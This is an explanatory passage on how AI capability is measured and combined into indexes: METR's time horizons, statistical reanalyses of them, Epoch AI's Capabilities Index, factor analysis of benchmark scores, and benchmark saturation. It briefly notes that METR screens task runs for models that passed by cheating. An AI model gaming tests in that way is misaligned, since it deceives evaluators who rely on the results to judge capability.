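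On benchmark scores, Lewis argues that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but is not 50% better. Someone can also score zero despite having some ability, or get full marks without having mastered the subject. The value of each extra point depends on the job. An autopilot is useless until it is almost perfect, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs on a few per cent of its attempts would already be transformative.

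Ratings from head-to-head contests, such as the Elo ratings used in chess, do better because a fixed difference in rating always means the same odds of winning. But those odds don't measure how much better one model is than another at the task itself. If a model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, which doesn't mean it is 1,000 times better at programming.

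On an index such as the ECI, the distances between models depend on the curve that the statistician chooses to convert scores into capability. With the usual S-shaped curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other curves fit the data about equally well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the broad picture would stay the same. The larger problem is that designers write benchmarks to separate the models of their day. Many new tests of reasoning appeared in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the new tests separate models more sharply, steady improvement would look like an acceleration. METR's task suite also combines easy tasks with harder ones of a different kind, so the speed-up that both measures show in 2024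 may be a shared distortion. Lewis calls the evidence for this "far from conclusive", because a real acceleration would produce much the same data.

Pretraining loss is measured in real units, like a physical quantity, but Lewis compares it to reaction time in people. Faster reactions correlate somewhat with higher intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent. Similarly, a model that halves its prediction error has not necessarily doubled its ability to do anything else.

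Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to them. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, this upgrade would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5.

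Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in time horizons has more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for that person, a pattern that also appears in psychologists' data on response times. If a model's ability rose steadily, the length of the tasks it can do would then rise exponentially. In METR's data, the horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. That share can therefore rise linearly while the horizon rises exponentially, and we cannot tell from the data which is closer to capability.

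### Order and outside anchors

Lewis accepts that claims about order mostly still hold. If one model beats another on a range of tests, it is probably more capable, and this conclusion needs no assumption about the size of the gap. Some claims about speed also hold. If one company took twelve months to get from model A's level to model B's and another took six, the second was twice as fast over that stretch on any scale that preserves the order. Acceleration over time is different, because it compares two separate stretches.

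A nowcast could therefore answer some useful questions without an interval scale, such as how likely it is that the best internal model is better than the best released one. The calculations behind the nowcast are harder to do without one, because the Kalman filter adds and averages surprises and so treats a one-unit gain as the same everywhere on the scale. A modeller would have to choose a working scale, then check whether the answers change much under another reasonable one.

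The other reply to Lewis is to tie the scale to something people already care about. Lewis considers money the least bad candidate. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Human working time is a similar anchor, and METR has begun to measure it directly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR researchers gave people eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours of active work to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8. Because hours of work are a ratio scale, "1.8 times as fast" has a fixed meaning. However, the figure comes from one task in a pilot study, and nobody knows whether another task would give a similar number.

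An anchor also has to keep tracking what it is meant to represent. By Lewis's account, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers found productivity effects between −20% and +20%. AI agents also changed the way many programmers work, but the time horizon trend showed no visible break.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most developed attempt to measure AI capability in a meaningful unit. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), arguing that AI agents failed more often because they couldn't string many steps together than because they lacked the knowledge or skill for a single step. Task length roughly measures how many steps a task needs.

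METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically collected about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For the 29% of tasks with no valid timings, it used an expert's estimate.

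METR then runs each model several times on every task, and checks for runs in which the model got a pass by cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The model's ability determines $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% success the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of $2^{1.39/\beta}$.

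The curve has only two parameters, so GPT-5's two published horizons determine it. The ratio of 137 minutes to 25 minutes implies a $\beta$ of about 0.56. With that slope, GPT-5 would complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-parameter curve is easy to understand but rigid. METR (2026) acknowledges that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, and that better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. According to Lewis, editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

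A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the model spends on it. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also does not mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and checked automatically, and the people who set the times had no background knowledge of the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Lewis cites a METR finding that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired workers on tasks from maintaining METR's own code. The human times, and therefore the horizons, could be far too long for a company that wants to compare AI with experienced staff.

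### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the task suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold at the four-month doubling time from METR's earlier data.

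The new tasks also show how much the anchor depends on judgement when tasks are this long. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. Timing several professionals as they spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, but without those timings, the human times at the top of the scale are expert guesses.

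Results were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR grades newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades are ordinal, so they show improvement but cannot give a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

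Tasks that a computer can check are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning, so models may improve faster on them than on other work. A nowcast of the time horizon would therefore estimate ability on well-specified technical tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tests but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

### Statistical checks on time horizons

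METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve $f$, built from smoothly joined pieces called splines:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

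All the AI models share the same $f$, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. In a fuller version, the statisticians also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and accounted for related tasks and for the tendency of repeated runs to give the same result. The last correction matters because repeated runs add less information than independent runs would. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent.

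The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 4-minute one. A slight gain in ability there moves the 50% point a long way. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis's objection thus applies even to a logarithmic scale.

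To check that the flat stretch was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside some groups of related tasks, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted results on the groups they had set aside. Both their versions beat the standard curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

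Today's best models are far above that region, so the flat stretch has little direct effect on their estimated level. But it does affect the historical data that would be used to estimate the usual pace of progress in a nowcast. The same problem could also occur among tasks that take people weeks, because difficulty may not keep rising evenly with human time. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding.

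Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their own estimates of each model's ability, the $\alpha$ in the formula. After a simple rescaling, the two series were almost identical, and closer to each other than METR's horizons were to the corrected horizons. So METR's chart may be a good record of ability on its tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and they assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound.

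*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times. METR treats each time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or from an estimate, and averages only the successful attempts. Including the uncertainty in the times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because an average of successes misses people who would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

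Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that varies with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave harder tasks to more able people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data.

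Other choices matter more for the newest models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Growth curves are also uncertain beyond the data. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable statistical models fit METR's results about equally well but give very different forecasts. This matters less for a nowcast than for a forecast, because a nowcast extends the curve by only a few months.

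The time horizon is precise enough to serve as a target, though one set by convention like GDP, if the modeller specifies the set of models, the tasks, the tools, the budget and the success rate. At a doubling every 3.6 months, an error of 2.3 times in the level equals a little over four months of progress, which is longer than many of the gaps a nowcast would have to fill. A modeller could avoid most of this error by reporting ratios instead of hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5 whether the people METR timed were fast or slow, because an error that multiplies both horizons by the same factor cancels. However, a ratio to an older model doesn't show how much human work the new one can do, which was the reason for measuring capability in hours.

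## Combining many benchmarks into one index

METR's time horizon is based on one organisation's tasks, most of them technical, whereas the ECI combines dozens of benchmarks written by many groups. The ECI is therefore a better test of the second premise, that the available signals share a common component. Epoch AI calculates it with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate test-takers' ability and test difficulty on one scale. If one class sits an easy exam and another sits a hard one, their raw marks aren't comparable. But if some students sit both exams, we can use their marks to estimate how much harder the second exam is, and then compare the two classes.

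### Capability, difficulty and slope

For the ECI, the test-takers are AI models and the exams are benchmarks. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$, which METR also fits to its results, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $C_m$ is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point.

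*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and relates the slope to how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a slightly better model goes from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

Epoch AI gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

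| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model at 140 is 5.4 points short of the difficulty. On WeirdML, multiplying −5.4 by 0.08 gives −0.43, and $\sigma(-0.43)$ is 39%.

The slope also affects how precisely a score measures capability. Near the 50% mark, an error of five percentage points shifts the implied capability by 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML but only one on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is more precise for models near 145. For a model at 169, ARC-AGI is nearly useless because the expected score is above 99%, while the expected score on WeirdML is 87%, which leaves room to improve.

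### Linking models that share no benchmark

Few benchmarks are useful for both the models of 2023 and those of 2026. The ECI compares the two generations through models that took both the older and the newer tests. Epoch AI published some of the scores behind an earlier version of the index, including these on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems:

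| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | ECI in that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | no score | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 126 |
| o3 (high) | no score | 84% | 144 |

Llama 2-7B and o3 have no benchmark in common here, but GPT-4o mini links them because it has scores on both tests. For simplicity, this example gives both tests a slope of 0.2. Llama 2-7B's 17% on GSM8K then puts it 8 points below that test's difficulty. GPT-4o mini is 12 points above the difficulty of GSM8K and 13 points below that of OTIS Mock AIME, so OTIS Mock AIME is about 25 points harder. o3's 84% on OTIS Mock AIME puts it 8 points above that test's difficulty. The gap between Llama 2-7B and o3 is therefore about 41 points (8 + 25 + 8). Epoch AI's fit, which estimated each slope separately and used many other links, put the gap at 46.

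This link is weak because only five models in the published table had scores on both tests, and they all scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. At a slope of 0.2, the difference between scoring 1% and 2% corresponds to 3.5 points of capability. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, on which both older and newer models get middling scores, do more to link the two ends of the scale. Ho and colleagues had a similar problem at the top of the scale. They suspected that their fit exaggerated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because hardly any model had done well on them yet.

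A link is also inaccurate if the linking model is unusually good at one of the tests. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini heavily on school maths, its 91% on GSM8K would overstate its general ability. The fit would then overestimate how much harder OTIS Mock AIME is than GSM8K, and therefore how far new models are ahead of old ones. Using many linking models with different strengths would reduce this error, but it would not remove bias from practices all developers share, such as training on old public benchmarks.

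### Why the scale needs two anchors

The formula depends only on the product of the slope and the gap between capability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no expected score, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. The data can't determine where zero lies on the scale or how large its unit is, so someone has to fix both, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

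Ho and colleagues did this by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now uses two AI models instead, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. A score of 170, for example, would mean that a model is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

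### Noise and the credible interval

Actual scores scatter around the curve. Ho and colleagues fitted it by least squares, choosing the values that made the squared errors as small as possible. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of possible values for every parameter and narrows it using the data. In this version, a score follows a *beta distribution*, a bell-like or lopsided curve that only covers values between 0 and 1. Its mean is the expected score $\mu$, and its standard deviation is

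$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's own noise level. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.10, scores typically miss by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, and by 6 points when it is 90%. The fit estimates $\sigma_b$ from the data, so an erratic benchmark gets less influence. The beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces such scores with 0.001 and 0.999, a choice to which the index is sensitive according to Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

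The fitting procedure produces thousands of *draws*, each a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that is plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is its average capability over the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change. Two models can be compared by calculating the share of draws in which the first is ahead. This is better than checking whether their intervals overlap, because some errors, such as a misjudged benchmark difficulty, affect both models alike.

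Epoch AI applies the anchors to every draw, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval. Uncertainty about them instead widens the intervals of the other models, which Epoch AI scores relative to these two. The intervals do not account for uncertainty about the formula itself, so a narrow interval can be in the wrong place if capability is not really one number or if developers have trained for the tests.

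### The founding study and the scores in late 2026

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, even after dropping models with three scores or fewer. Their fit, which gave each model a single number, explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. However, they tested the fit on the same scores they had used to produce it.

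A comparison with METR's time horizons was a harder test, since the fit does not use human working time. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked the line on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough overlapping data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models. A high correlation is easy to get with so few.

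Epoch AI reports that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GPT-6 Astra at 169 in October, 19 points above GPT-5. By the original rule, that is 3.8 doublings, which would turn GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes into about 32 hours. METR reported in November that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a working week. The agreement is good for a rule that old, although "about a working week" is a loose figure and both organisations had changed their methods since. It suggests that the two measures have a common component, but this may be narrower than general capability because both measures depend mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

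Mantell and Stewart also put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. On the WeirdML curve above, 166 corresponds to an expected 84% and 169 to 87%. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, have since taken the lead.

### METR's capability index

METR has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment and colleagues document its modelling method in an appendix to their November 2026 update, and a second appendix covers how they estimate task difficulty. The update covers METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development, a narrower field than the ECI covers. METR runs these evaluations itself, while Epoch AI takes many of its scores from benchmark authors and AI developers.

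Epoch AI's ECI uses one score per model for a whole benchmark, so the benchmark's slope has to represent its mix of easy and hard tasks. METR records the result of each task separately. A statistician can then estimate a difficulty for each task, as examiners do with exam questions, and see directly which tasks separate the best models. Nguyen and Fithian did this in their reanalysis of METR's data.

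Task-level data can also anchor an index to human time. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty by fitting an item response model to AI results on several benchmarks, then relates that difficulty to the time people need. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the researchers could infer human times for benchmarks that nobody had timed. The time horizons they estimated doubled about every six months, in line with METR's earlier trend. A scale in human hours is easier to interpret than one pinned to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But the conversion has to hold across the whole range, and Nguyen and Fithian found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An error there would make a new benchmark's inferred times look more precise than they are.

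### The ECI beside a dynamic factor model

The ECI's formula is close to the measurement equation that central banks use. Rearranged, it becomes

$$\log\frac{\text{expected score}}{1-\text{expected score}} = \alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$$

Capability corresponds to the factor, and the slope to the loading. Difficulty only shifts the line up or down. Both methods infer an unobserved quantity from whichever indicators are available and skip the missing ones, so Epoch AI doesn't need to run every model on every benchmark.

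Unlike a dynamic factor model, however, the ECI has no transition equation linking this month's factor to last month's. It estimates each AI model's capability without regard to when the model came out or what came before it. Its prior treats all capabilities within a very wide range as equally likely.

The effect is largest for a new model with few results. Suppose that a model's first scores put it at 172 with a standard deviation of 4, and that the trend of its predecessors points to 169 with a standard deviation of 2. The ECI would be 172. A nowcast with a transition equation would start from 169 and give the new evidence a weight of

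$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 4^2} = 0.2$$

so its estimate would be 169.6. The nowcast is better protected against a few lucky scores, but it would be slow to register a real jump.

Epoch AI has a good reason to leave time and training compute out of the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that capability had risen roughly linearly over time, which is informative only because they had not assumed it. Similarly, an index that used compute to estimate capability could not provide independent evidence of how much capability improves with compute. The ECI also excludes data on users and revenue. A correlation among benchmarks therefore supports the second premise only for benchmarks and does not show whether the other signals share the same component.

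Selective publication can bias the ECI just as it can bias a factor model. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, and it reduces the problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards that report results regardless of outcome. It also requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% before including it in the fit, which guards against estimates based only on tests that were trivial or impossible for the model. As a result, a very strong new model can lack an ECI until someone has run it on enough hard benchmarks, and a nowcast would have to estimate its capabilities in the meantime.

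### Whether one factor is enough

Benchmark scores are strongly correlated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If programming and mathematics drew on unrelated abilities, the correlation across categories should have been much lower.

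*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines how many factors such data contain. It uses a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each being one AI model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The main tests use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

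Zhu first counted factors using parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The first factor accounted for as much variation as nine and a half of the twelve benchmarks, and the second for less than that of one benchmark, well short of the threshold. By this test, one factor was enough, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

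In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors extracted from them. With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks weak relationships towards zero, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. The gain was small, but chance alone was unlikely to produce it. The three factors also did better with the elastic net, another linear method, but the average did better with random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees.

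The linear results deserve more weight, because the tree methods made larger errors whichever summary they used. They are still weak evidence against a single index, because Zhu's plan had not specified a method for the comparison in advance and the test covered only 96 configurations from one leaderboard. The single index in this test was also a plain average, while the ECI allows for each benchmark's difficulty and slope. The results don't point to a separate economic ability either, because three factors improved the predictions for most of the other benchmarks by about as much. The scores probably contain some structure beyond the first factor, but it is too weak for parallel analysis to detect in a sample this small.

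The number of factors a researcher finds depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu notes that earlier studies found one, three and eight factors, using different models, benchmarks and rules. For a nowcast, working out what the first factor represents is harder than counting the factors.

### Shared progress or shared ability

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Any two abilities that improved steadily from 2023 to 2026 will be correlated across models from those years, even if work on one did nothing for the other. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half of the variation in the first factor. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point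 fall.

Central banks avoid much of this difficulty by using growth rates. Retail sales and industrial production both rise over the decades, but the factor model requires them to speed up and slow down together. The published AI correlations are a weaker test because they mostly compare levels, which shows only that benchmarks have risen together. The weights in a nowcast depend on whether an unexpectedly good result on one benchmark is a reason to expect good results on the others, and these correlations don't establish that.

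Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds produce similar tables of benchmark scores, but a nowcast would be more likely to stay accurate after a change of strategy in a deep world. If a developer in a contingent world moved its spending from mathematics to programming, scores in the two would stop rising together, and loadings estimated from earlier years would be wrong.

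That article's evidence for the contingent view is a second dimension in the scores. Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the benchmark scores that capture as much variation as possible. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was borderline significant. Its largest positive weights were on tests of AI agents doing office work, operating computers and playing a factory-building game, and its negative weights were on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

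Strength in agentic work at the expense of mathematics fits what Anthropic appears to have aimed for. If training for one had improved the other equally, there should be no second dimension. According to the article, this is weak evidence. The analysis also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which can create or hide a small component. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders rarely know what developers trained on, so they can't easily be sure that any benchmark qualifies.

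### A version with four axes

Researchers outside Epoch AI have extended the index to four abilities per model. Each benchmark has a loading on each ability, and the expected score rises with the weighted sum

$$\sigma(a_{b1}\theta_{m1} + a_{b2}\theta_{m2} + a_{b3}\theta_{m3} + a_{b4}\theta_{m4} - d_b)$$

with a floor for benchmarks on which a model can score by guessing. The four $\theta$ values are a model's abilities, the $a$ values are the benchmark's loadings, and $d_b$ is its difficulty. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that loaded on them most purely: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and legacy question answering.

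A comparison with people motivated the use of four axes. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse is true for many AI models, so no single difficulty scale can fit both groups. The four-axis version also predicted held-out scores considerably better than a one-axis version of the same model.

However, it needed much stronger assumptions. The table of scores was only 6% full, partly because the researchers treated each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker. With so many gaps, different arrangements of the four axes fitted equally well, and repeated runs settled on different ones. To get a single set of axes, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people on every axis, and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last, with larger improvements when more time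 has passed between them. Even then, four of the ten runs disagreed with the rest about the human groups and 18 older or smaller models.

The assumption about successive releases is a step towards the transition equation that the ECI lacks. It also shows a drawback of adding factors, because part of the estimated progress now comes from assuming that there is progress. This matters most where data are missing. No frontier model had results on the tests that define the legacy axis, so current models' estimates on that axis came almost entirely from the assumptions.

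### What a single number loses

Two models with the same ECI can have quite different abilities. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses a separate index for each field. Through most generations, Claude models did better on software benchmarks than their general ECI implied, and worse on mathematics. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, when their fit underestimated the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming benchmark and of Google's Gemini models on one that involves images.

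If a developer's next model were 6 points better at programming and no better at anything else, and programming had half the effective weight in the index, the ECI would rise by about 3 points. A model 3 points better at everything would produce the same rise. Someone using the ECI to anticipate the automation of software work would therefore underestimate the first model, and someone interested in scientific reasoning would overestimate it. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI while leading its own field.

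Epoch AI's domain-specific indexes recover some of this detail. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model with a maths ECI of 160 does as well at maths as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The Cyber ECI also includes security benchmarks that the general index leaves out. Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 171 on the Cyber ECI in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was at 160, roughly where the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier.

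The narrower indexes rest on fewer scores. Epoch AI calculates one for a model that scores between 5% and 95% on as few as two benchmarks in the domain. Mantell and Stewart advise caution about Cyber ECI values that come from only a few tests. With two benchmarks, a developer's special preparation for either one could account for much of the result.

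## Benchmark saturation and loss of precision

An index based on two benchmarks becomes even less precise when a model gets nearly full marks on both. Such benchmarks are *saturated*, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Saturation threatens the third premise, that the relation between the signals and the quantity stays known as AI improves. A benchmark's tasks stay the same while models get better, unlike retail sales, which remain a usable indicator however large the economy becomes.

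### The information in a single score

The ECI's curve and noise formula determine how precisely one score measures capability. If a model's expected score is $\mu$, one extra index point of capability raises that score by about $\alpha\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of $2\sigma\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, where $\sigma$ is the benchmark's noise level. Dividing the noise by the gain gives the standard error in index points, and the *information* in the score is one over its square:

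$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\alpha\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}, \qquad \text{information} \approx \frac{\alpha^2\mu(1-\mu)}{4\sigma^2}$$

The table uses ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and an assumed noise level of 0.1. The last column is the weight the score would get in a nowcast whose estimate already had a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Expected score | Gain from one more ECI point | Noise in the score | Standard error (ECI points) | Weight in the nowcast |
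|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 percentage points | 10 percentage points | 1.9 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 0.04 |

As a score approaches the ceiling, its sensitivity to capability falls faster than its noise. About 25 independent scores of 99% would provide as much information as one score of 50%. The formula is symmetric, so a score of 1% is as imprecise as one of 99%. A benchmark is therefore informative only about models whose capability is close to its difficulty.

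On ARC-AGI, scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. The leading ECI rose by 19 points between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and October 2026, and at that pace the best models would cross this range in about ten months. WeirdML has a shallower slope, so the same range of scores covers 35 points and would take more than two years to cross. But with the same noise level, an ECI estimate from WeirdML would have a standard error of 5 points even at the centre of the range.

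These standard errors are too small because the calculation treats the slope and difficulty as known, when Epoch AI has to estimate both. A symmetric error is also misleading near the ceiling, where a very high score rules out low capability much better than it rules out even higher capability. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, fits this pattern, extending about 2.5 points below the estimate of 154.0 and 4.4 points above it.

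Anyone following raw scores could also mistake saturation for a slowdown. If models improved steadily, ten ECI points at a time, starting at ARC-AGI's difficulty, their expected scores on that benchmark would be 50%, 89%, 98.5% and 99.8%.

*SimGuide* (2026) compared ways of informing an AI agent about a user's preferences, running the same five comparisons on three models. It found significant differences in all five with Llama 3.3 70B, three with GPT-4o, and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three. Claude had perfect scores on most tasks under four of the six conditions, which left little room for one method to beat another.

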